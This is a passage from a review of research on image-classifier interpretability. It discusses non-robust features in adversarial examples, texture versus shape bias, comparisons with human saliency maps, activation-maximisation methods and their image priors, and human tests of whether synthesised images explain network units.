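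*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear model that used only these features and was trained on the random-target pictures classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. This is a weak lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might have leaked more. The same kind of model trained on the fixed-target pictures got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 63.3% is therefore higher than non-robust features would achieve alone, but the 43.7% doesn't seem to be inflated in this way.

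A second objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, then kept the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes as digits. A second network, trained only on the clothes with those labels, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. He regards both results as distillation, in which a trained network's outputs, even the wrong ones, pass on information about how it works.

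Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept much of that description but say it supports their view. A first network may label a horse on a green background "frog", and a second network trained on that mistake will learn to associate green with frogs. This helps on ordinary pictures only because green predicts frogs there too. If the first network's features did not predict the classes, copying them would not produce a good classifier.

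This is a reasonable reply, but Wallace's experiments show that learning from labels that look wrong does not prove that the features are invisible, since people can easily see a feature such as a green background. In the relabelling experiment, the evidence for invisible features comes from the small perturbations and from the fixed targets, which made the visible content misleading.

Nakkiran showed that some perturbations carry no usable feature at all. He searched for pictures that would fool one network $f$ while ten other networks $f_i$, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, continued to give the correct label $y$:

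$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Perturbations found by a search that makes this sum small still fooled $f$ 99.3% of the time. They had the intended effect on a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary perturbations. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network gave the true class for 2.8% of ordinary pictures and the shifted class for 70.8%. It had learned from the visible content and gained nothing useful from the perturbations.

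This also weakens the idea that any collection of a network's wrong answers will transfer what the network has learned, because these did not. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial perturbations use real features, only that enough of them do for the problem to remain even if a network had no accidental faults.

Nakkiran's comparison runs also show that the preference for faint cues depends on the set-up. When he limited the total length of ordinary perturbations, the new network gave the true class slightly more often than the shifted one, 33.2% against 27.3%. When he limited the change to each pixel value instead, the network followed the visible content more often, giving the shifted class 40.4% of the time and the true class 23.7%. Both true-class scores are far above what his special perturbations gave, so the faint cues were still present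 in both cases.

### Sorting perturbations into features and errors

Both kinds of perturbation exist, so the next question is how often an attack produces each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a measure based on Nakkiran's observation that perturbations without useful features rarely transfer to other networks. The researchers trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs into one function $\tilde f$. They then measured how much a perturbation changed this average:

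$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is its usual value for two ordinary pictures, one from the original class and one from the target class. A result near 1 means the other copies also respond as if the picture had changed class. A result near 0 indicates an adversarial bug, which affects only the network under attack.

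For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the answer depended on the size of the perturbation. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture, 51.4% of successful perturbations scored below 0.05. That share fell to 32.3% at 3/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. A tiny change is often enough to exploit an accidental fault, whereas larger changes mostly alter features that the copies share. A robust classifier showed the same shift, but only at much larger perturbations.

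Some independent evidence supports the distinction. The researchers took pictures that already fooled the network and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, where the network returned to the right answer in 85.7% of cases. However, the researchers expect real perturbations to lie on a continuum, so any cutoff between the two kinds is partly a matter of choice. The measure also assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features, which may not hold for every architecture.

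### A training set with the faint cues removed

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, which was to remove the non-robust features from the training data and keep the rest. They took a robust classifier and, for each training picture $x$, searched for another picture $x_r$ that gave nearly the same representation:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \| R(x_r) - R(x) \|$$

Each search started from a different training picture chosen at random, and $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Whatever remained of the starting picture was therefore unrelated to the label on average. In principle, only the features that the robust classifier used could predict the labels. This assumes that the search does not change any other features, which is not guaranteed.

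They then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way, with no adversary. For comparison, they built a second set by the same method from a standard classifier. Its pictures mostly looked like the starting pictures, so to a person they seemed mislabelled. On CIFAR-10 the networks labelled these shares of test pictures correctly:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Perturbed by up to 0.25 | Perturbed by up to 0.5 |
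|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, pictures built from a standard classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified pictures made a network much more resistant to adversarial perturbations, without any change to the training method. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to these perturbations comes partly from the data. The last row is further evidence that a network can perform well after training on pictures whose visible content is unrelated to their labels.

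The robustified network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later tests found an even larger gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stronger set of attacks and found that little robustness remained when they limited the change to each pixel. They also trained networks on robustified pictures with methods that do not use labels, and accuracy under attack fell as low as 0.23%. They doubt that anyone has yet extracted truly robust features from a real dataset.

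*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues instead that a robust feature often contains smaller non-robust ones, which ordinary training can learn. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a network trained on robustified pictures got 2.0% right, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Only 6.4% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.05 on the researchers' measure, too few for accidental faults to explain the gap. Apparently the network had learned non-robust features from the supposedly robust pictures. To check this, the researchers used the network to build another robustified set. The new pictures looked mostly like their starting pictures, as they do when the source is a standard classifier.

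### Faint parts of visible things

If robust features contain non-robust ones, the features in adversarial perturbations may be more closely related to what people recognise than they appear. A non-robust feature could be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise. It could also respond to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which looks meaningless when a perturbation adds it to a picture of a truck.

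Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) combined the two kinds of dataset in one test in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, so that only non-robust features were helpful, and tested them on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two sorts of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing. If the relabelling used fixed targets, they should do worse than guessing, because the visible content had taught them the wrong classes.

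Networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23% on the robustified CIFAR-10 test pictures. Those trained with fixed targets, which rule out Goh's leakage, scored 11% to 14%. Guessing would score 10%, but robust features were lowering the networks' score. In a similar test on nine groups of ImageNet animals, fixed-target networks scored 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features respond to parts of the same patterns as robust ones.

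The conclusion assumes that the test pictures contain no separate non-robust features, and the 2026 results give reason to doubt that. Some of the above-chance accuracy could come from faint cues that the robustifying process left behind. The experiment makes it plausible that some of the invisible features belong to visible things, but it can't show how many.

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They argue that a feature people rely on should help with many ways of learning from pictures, not just with predicting labels. They trained networks by four methods: ordinary training with labels; contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They used original pictures,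 robustified pictures, and pictures built from a standard classifier, then fitted a linear classifier to each representation.

Each result is a fraction of the accuracy that the same training method reached with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features reached 0.645 with ordinary training. With contrastive learning they reached only 0.074, while robust features reached 0.775. Perturbations made against a network trained by one method also transferred poorly to networks trained by another.

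Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This fits their results, but the test may be harsher than it looks, because their non-robust pictures still showed the visible content of a randomly chosen photograph. Training without labels strongly favours representing that content over a faint pattern on top of it. The features still predict the labels, which is what Ilyas and colleagues meant by useful. Li and colleagues do show that whether a network learns these features depends heavily on what training rewards, so results from ordinary classifiers may not carry over to networks trained in other ways.

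### Texture against shape

Many predictive cues are easy to see, but people may still give them little weight. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with neural style transfer, which can give a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. They showed such pictures to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters and were then the usual kind of image classifier. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard ResNet-50 about 22%.

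For years researchers took this as the main difference between human and machine vision. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, describe three problems with the test. The transferred texture carried colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched the "texture" class may have been based on those instead. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the picture than the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons of the classes, which may have steered them towards shape.

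The test also measures which cue has more influence when two cues conflict, and a classifier may not need that cue to answer correctly. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to a class for the right shape and 3 for the right texture. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" gets 2 points and "elephant" gets 3, so the classifier answers "elephant" and looks dependent on texture. If the cat's fur is blurred away instead, "cat" gets 2 points and every other class gets none, so the classifier still answers "cat" without using texture.

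Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disturbs the overall shape, and using a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges reduces texture, and converting to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise mask, and chose its category from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

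A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% when the overall shape was disturbed, but only 28% with the 6 by 6 shuffle. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept much more of its accuracy. The 6 by 6 shuffle also reduced people's accuracy the most, but they kept 76%.

Newer training methods closed much of the gap. The same architecture with modern training kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. Others, including versions of EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended strongly on the shapes of parts. Networks trained on pictures together with text came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues also found that medical image classifiers relied more on colour, while satellite and aerial image classifiers relied more on texture.

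These percentages don't rank the cues by importance, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight edges that no ordinary photograph contains, so a network may fail because the picture is strange rather than because a cue is missing. Comparisons between people and networks on the same pictures are safer. They suggest that people and older networks both depend on the shapes of parts, but that people can cope much better when those parts are broken up.

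### Maps of the regions that matter

People and networks could use the same kind of cue but look for it in different places. Linsley and colleagues used two online games to record which parts of ImageNet pictures people find important. In both, one player selects regions of a picture to reveal on a blank canvas until a second player can name the object. The second player is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 pictures, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. Averaging over players gives a map of how often people picked each pixel.

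These maps are better evidence than asking people what they look for, because another player had to recognise the object from the selected regions. This applies most clearly to Clicktionary, since ClickMe players may have learned to pick whatever helped the network.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared such maps with 84 networks. For each network, they ranked the pixels by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each one, then measured the rank correlation between this ranking and the human one. They divided the result by 0.66, the average rank correlation between two halves of the human participants, so a score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as the two halves agree with each other.

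DenseNet121 agreed most with people, scoring 38%. People mostly picked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks responded more to the surroundings. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network in the study, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 22%. Only half of the networks scored higher than a single average map, which mainly reflects people's tendency to click near the middle.

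Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Clicktionary maps and in a new experiment, in which 199 people saw only some of the important pixels for 400 milliseconds and then had to tell animals from other things. But the trade-off seems avoidable. When the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalised differences between a network's map and the human one, the networks became both more accurate and more similar to people.

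The low scores may partly reflect the use of gradients to make the network maps. Like the moth classifier's weights, gradients can highlight a background region that the network uses only to correct for lighting. They also show how the network's output changes when a pixel changes slightly, whereas the human maps show which regions are enough for recognition. Fel and colleagues chose gradients because they could compute them the same way for all 84 networks. Covering the same regions for people and networks would allow a more direct comparison.

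The results also cover networks that existed by 2022. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same trade-off from the same three sets of human data. Extending the trend to later classifiers would be risky, particularly as Burgert and colleagues found that some newer ones respond to missing cues more like people do.

### How much ordinary decisions depend on invisible features

The relabelling experiments establish that a standard network can learn features that people do not notice and use them to classify ordinary photographs. They do not show what share of a normal classifier's decisions depends on such features. If that share were 63.3% or 87.7%, then by the same reasoning 85.4% of decisions would depend on the features kept in robustified pictures, since networks trained on those pictures got 85.4% right, and the two shares would add up to far more than 100%. Most pictures evidently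 contain both kinds of cue, and either is often enough to classify them.

Successful attacks don't show how much a classifier relies on non-robust features in ordinary photographs either. They show that these features can outweigh everything else when an adversary pushes them all in one direction, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs. As with the elephant-skinned cat, the cue that determines the classification when cues conflict may make little difference when they agree.

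A better test would remove the invisible features from ordinary test pictures and count how many answers change. Springer and colleagues came close to this when they gave robustified test pictures to a standard CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original pictures to between 56.3% and 79.9% on the robustified ones, depending on the robustness of the classifier used to make them. The robustified pictures also look artificial and have lost some visible detail, which probably explains part of the fall and would make the invisible features seem more important than they are. However, if these pictures still contain non-robust features, as the 2026 work suggests, the true effect could be larger. Standard classifiers can use features that people do not see, but nobody has measured what share of their everyday decisions depends on them.

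## How ideal inputs are made, and what the method adds to the picture

Removing cues from photographs can only test the cues a researcher thought to remove. Searching for an ideal input, known as activation maximisation, doesn't require the researcher to choose cues in advance. A computer changes a picture in whatever way raises the class score, and people then look at what has appeared. However, some of what appears may come from how the researcher set up the search.

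Most versions of the search look for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big[\,S_c(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for pictures the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts against the class score.

### The search step by step

The penalty adds one term to the gradient step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

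A single pixel shows how the two terms balance. Let $x$ be the pixel's difference from mid-grey. Suppose the class score rises by 3 for each unit of $x$, and the penalty term is $x^2/2$, which has slope $x$. With a step size of 0.5, the pixel moves from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25 and 2.625, and settles at 3, where the penalty grows as fast as the score. Without the penalty, it would rise by 1.5 at every step forever. A pixel that adds only 0.3 to the score per unit would settle at 0.3 and stay almost grey. In a real network, the slope for each pixel depends on all the others, so the computer must recalculate it at every step.

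Researchers choose where the search starts and when it stops. In their 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues started with the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise and stopped when the network was 99.99% confident. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran each search for 2,560 steps.

One search returns one picture, even if the network responds to several kinds of input. Repeating the search from different noise often doesn't help, because the results tend to look alike, as the survey by Nguyen and colleagues notes. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose ideal input looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they searched for several pictures at once and favoured sets that differed, some pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly responded to fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon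 with a similar colour and texture.

Using the class score as the target can also mislead. A picture that scores high for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably score high for "impala" too, so it may show only the features the two animals share.

### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

Nguyen and colleagues made their unrecognisable pictures in 2014 with three methods, although they had hoped for recognisable ones. One method was gradient ascent. The other two used evolution, in which the computer makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. Evolution mostly failed on ImageNet when it changed individual pixels. The median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although the pictures for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. When evolution instead changed the settings of a small program that draws regular patterns, the median reached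 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

Their main explanation is that a classifier learns to divide pictures among its classes but not how likely a picture is to occur. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of starfish, so a search for high confidence can end deep inside the region but far from any photograph. An ImageNet classifier also cannot output "none of these", because its probabilities over the 1,000 classes must add up to one.

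The researchers tried to supply that missing answer by retraining the network with an extra class for fooling pictures. The median confidence that evolved pictures could reach then fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of drawing program into the extra class, apparently because it had learned to detect the program's style. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining gave no protection.

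Some of the fooling pictures make sense to a person who knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give such pictures, and they did well above chance on most of them. So a picture that people can't name without help may still contain features they can see.

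A search without a prior tends to produce fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to layers that skip pixels. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels between them under only one, so the gradient is larger at alternate pixels. Over many steps and layers, this produces a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues add that nobody fully understands why the patterns form. The data probably contribute as well. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a classifier can give the small differences between them a large weight, as the moth classifier did with moth and wall.

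### Image priors, from weakest to strongest

Each image prior excludes some pictures and may add something to the result that the classifier never learned. The risk of such additions grows with the strength of the prior.

The weakest common prior penalises large pixel values, as in the one-pixel example. This rules out extreme brightness and colour. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical result as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in important places. The grey comes from the penalty, so it isn't evidence that a plain background raises the classifier's score for the class.

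The next kind penalises roughness, by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels or by slightly blurring the picture at each step. Both suppress real edges along with fine noise, so an ideal input for "hedgehog" might look soft only because the method suppressed its sharp spines. Olah and colleagues instead let the search adjust waves of different widths, scaled so that fine patterns had no advantage over coarse ones. This reduced the noise. In principle it changes only the path of the search, not which picture scores highest, but they could not tell whether it merely sped up the search or also steered it towards a different result.

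Random shifts rule out patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Before each step, the computer moves, rotates or resizes the picture by a random amount $\tau$, so the search maximises an average:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,S_c(\tau(x))\,\big]$$

Olah and colleagues moved the picture by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then moved it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes break up a checkerboard pattern but not a dog's face. However, a large shift also hides any real sensitivity to position. Similarly, if the search rotates the picture through all angles, the result cannot show whether the classifier's response depends on which way up a dog is.

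These priors worked on older networks and often failed on newer, deeper ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that ideal inputs for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, treats a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its peaks fall. They fix every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and let the search change only the phases:

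$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits a picture into waves, and its inverse $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ puts the picture back together. The method fixes the waves' magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

MACO's fixed magnitudes rule out any picture with an unusual balance of coarse and fine detail. Six other classifiers gave MACO's pictures the intended label 48% to 97% of the time, depending on the classifier and on the network the pictures came from. For pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method, the range was 20% to 64%. But fixed magnitudes also fix the total amount of contrast, so the search has to put that contrast somewhere, whether or not it contributes to the classifier's response. Fel and colleagues therefore fade out the areas where the gradient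 stayed small during the search.

The researchers also found a trade-off between looking natural and scoring highly. MACO crops the picture at random and adds random noise during the search. Removing the cropping raised the average class score from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real photographs. The researchers concede that showing an accidental feature of the data may require a picture with unnatural magnitudes, which MACO cannot make.

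### A generator that has learned to draw

The strongest priors come from a second network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a code $z$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its training had taught it to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations in a late layer of a classifier called CaffeNet, and to make the results hard to tell from real photographs. The search then changes the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

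$$z^* = \arg\max_z\ \big[\,S_c(G(z)) - \lambda\,\|z\|\,\big], \qquad x^* = G(z^*)$$

Limiting the search to images the generator can draw excludes most noise. The pictures look almost like photographs, with whole objects, lighting and backgrounds, but any of these could come from the generator rather than the classifier. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

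To find out how much the generator contributed, the researchers trained three new networks, each with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator drew mostly normal objects for the ordinary classes, but cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred ones for the altered classes, so it evidently does not force every result to look like a normal photograph.

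They ran a similar test on classes for which the method had failed to produce a standard view of the whole object. In one of these, "tabby cat", only 3% of the training photographs showed such a view. When they moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the method produced a standing tabby seen from the front. So at least some of the method's strange cats reflect the photographs the network learned from.

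Both tests changed things that anyone can see, so they don't show that the generator could draw a faint pattern that people overlook. Its training did not reward learning such patterns. Its results also got worse when the network under study was designed differently from CaffeNet, so part of their realism may depend on that network being similar to CaffeNet.

Montavon and colleagues give the formula for a prior that knows exactly how likely each picture is. The search then maximises

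$$\log p(c\,|\,x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x\,|\,c) + \text{constant}$$

If the classifier's probabilities are also correct, the result is the most likely photograph of the class. Any correct classifier would give the same result, so it would tell us about photographs rather than about this particular classifier. Such a prior also dominates easily. Unlike a class score, which has no upper limit, the first term of the formula can never exceed zero. Once the classifier assigns the class a probability of 99%, raising that to 100% would add only about 0.01, so the prior determines almost everything else in the picture.

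### The dumbbell with an arm

A weak prior can be enough to expose a feature that nobody was looking for. In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) searched for pictures that one of the company's networks would classify as dumbbells. Their prior only required the pictures to resemble photographs in simple ways, such as having correlated neighbouring pixels. The resulting dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it.

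This is good evidence that the arm came from the network, because a prior that only relates neighbouring pixels cannot produce an arm, so arm-like shapes must have raised the network's score. It is weaker evidence about how the network classifies ordinary photographs. The post does not give the score without the arm, and the network may still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. A person might also use an arm as a clue to a blurry dumbbell without thinking it is part of one.

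The same reasoning is weaker when a generator makes the image. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the ideal input for "lawn mower" includes grass, we can be more confident that the classifier has learned to pay attention to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers may have learned to draw grass around them. To find out whether the grass came from the classifier or the generator, one would have to remove it and see whether the classifier's score falls.

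### Keeping the network's activations natural

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) judge a picture by the activations it produces inside the network. Critics had found that ideal inputs produce very different activations from photographs, and the method is meant to avoid this. It starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the network gives every class about the same probability. It then raises the chosen class's score while penalising roughness and randomly resizing, rotating and shifting the image.

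Tagade and Rumbelow use natural activations to choose the random changes, though nothing in this search rewards such activations directly. They tried 125 combinations of changes for the class "goldfish" in the network ResNet-18, and compared the activations from each result with the average activations over 100 goldfish photographs. For each layer, they ranked both sets of activations by size and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. They kept the combination with the highest average agreement over all layers, 0.564, though the next four were within 0.004 of it.

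They then used these settings for 11 randomly chosen classes. In ResNet-18 the ideal inputs had an average agreement of 0.54 with the class average, compared with 0.50 for single photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. In InceptionV1 the figures were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. Their three example pictures from the older method of Olah and colleagues scored between 0.22 and 0.33.

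That is a clear improvement on the older method. But scoring higher than real photographs is less impressive than it sounds, because each photograph has peculiarities that averaging removes. A picture that combined typical parts of many goldfish could be closer to the average than any photograph of a real goldfish. Even photographs of the wrong class score 0.41, so most of the agreement does not depend on the class.

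The pictures did lead to predictions that Tagade and Rumbelow could test. ResNet-18's ideal input for "academic gown" included a prominent face, which few people would call part of a gown. The ideal input for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn with a gown, had a much fainter face. The researchers predicted that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if there was a face in the photograph. On photographs of mortarboards without faces, the network was right 92.3% of the time and gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.05. On those with a face but no gown, it was right 70.5% of the time, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose to 0.25.

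This goes further than the dumbbell because it tests the picture against new photographs. But photographs with faces probably differ in other ways, such as how large the cap appears, and a stricter test would cover the face in the same photograph. A second prediction has weaker support. The face on the gown was light-skinned, and the network recognised gowns on lighter-skinned people 72.5% of the time and on darker-skinned people 60% of the time. With about 50 photographs in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. (The true numbers must have been slightly different, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number.)

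*Feature Accentuation* (2024) builds natural activations into the search by starting from a real photograph and penalising changes that move the activations in a chosen layer away from those of that photograph. The result exaggerates whatever in the photograph supports a class. For example, it suggests that a network mistook a barber shop for a truck because of a wrinkled curtain. The method can still add features that the network did not detect in the original. When the target class is school bus, it turns a photograph of an iguana into something with bus-like parts. The paper therefore recommends hiding the changes wherever a separate measure finds that the original photograph did not support the class.

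### Whether priors reveal or conceal

Ilyas and colleagues object that a prior hides features a standard classifier uses. This objection applies to all these methods, since each makes pictures readable by removing patterns that people can't read. They conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They propose applying the prior during training instead of to the picture, and they describe robust training as a prior of this kind.

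The argument works if a faithful explanation must include everything the classifier uses, but very few explanations of any large network would meet that standard. The conclusion does not follow if a faithful explanation only has to be right about what it includes. The dumbbell's arm can be a real feature of the network even if the picture leaves out a faint texture that the network also uses.

Defenders of priors reply that the missing patterns hardly matter. Olah and colleagues describe the noise as a kind of cheating that activates neurons in ways that do not occur in real life, and say we have to get past it to learn how a network behaves in practice. They acknowledge that strong priors give realistic pictures that may mislead, while weak priors avoid misleading correlations but tell us less about real use. Montavon and colleagues would choose the prior to suit the purpose. For finding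 a model's faults, they recommend a prior that is slightly too weak, such as one that only favours natural colours, and for producing a typical example of a class that the model already predicts correctly, a stronger one.

The two sides are partly discussing different inputs. An ideal input made without a prior is far from any photograph, but the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found are present in ordinary photographs and predict their classes. The noise in an ideal input might consist of those features at many times their normal strength, or of faults specific to one network. The fooling pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved suggest a mixture. A second network of the same design, trained from different starting weights, gave the same label to about 64% of them, but a network of a different design did so for only 17% to 21%.

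To establish their view, supporters of Ilyas and colleagues would have to show that the patterns a given prior removes often change how a standard classifier labels ordinary photographs. The results on robustified pictures suggest this, but a fair test would have to remove only those patterns and no visible detail. Their case would be stronger if people who saw only the readable picture made confident but wrong predictions about the classifier, because the omission would then have misled them.

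The defenders need the opposite result from the same test, with answers that stay almost the same when the patterns are removed. They also have to show that what remains in the picture came from the classifier and not from the prior. Predictions like the one about faces and mortarboards are the right kind of evidence, but so far there are few of them. The defenders must also say who supplies the inputs, because pictures far from any photograph may never turn up if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. But in the case Nguyen and colleagues imagined, where a security camera accepts a patch of noise as an authorised face, the pictures that a prior excludes matter most.

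## Tests of whether synthesised images describe the network truthfully

If a synthesised image correctly shows what part of a network responds to, people who study it should get better at predicting how that part responds to photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, turns this idea into a measure:

$$\text{usefulness} = P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

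A high value is evidence that the image is faithful. A low value is harder to interpret, because the image may misrepresent the network, or it may be accurate but show a pattern that people can't use.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit more

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested images made with Olah and colleagues' method. They studied units inside Inception V1, an older ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet, rather than its class scores. A unit here is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image, and its activation is the average over all positions.

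On a typical trial, a person saw nine synthesised images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it as little as possible. The person then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. On other trials, the reference images were photographs, or there were none. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. They were more confident with photographs than with synthesised images, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider: 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs.

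Expertise made no significant difference, and it mattered little whether the researchers chose units at random or used ones whose images Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret. The number of reference images did matter. Given only one exciting image as a reference, people scored about 65% if it was synthesised and 73% if it was a photograph.

The synthesised images did contain information about the units. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the pictures people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that an explanation should show how a network behaves on natural pictures. But the result doesn't show that the synthesised images were wrong, as photographs may be easier to match with other photographs. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could, by taking the two photographs to be judged from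 opposite extremes of the unit's range.

### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is hidden

Supporters of synthesis say it separates the features that cause a network's response from those that merely accompany the causes. If so, synthesised images should be especially helpful for predicting how the response changes when someone hides part of a photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception V1 with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two versions of photographs that strongly excited a unit, one with a 90-pixel-wide square placed where it lowered the activation most and the other with the square where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the version that excited the unit more.

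Crowd workers were right about 67% of the time with synthesised images, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of synthesised and real images. Those who saw no reference images scored 60%, so the synthesised images improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Someone who always picked the version with the main object less hidden would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers who took the test scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

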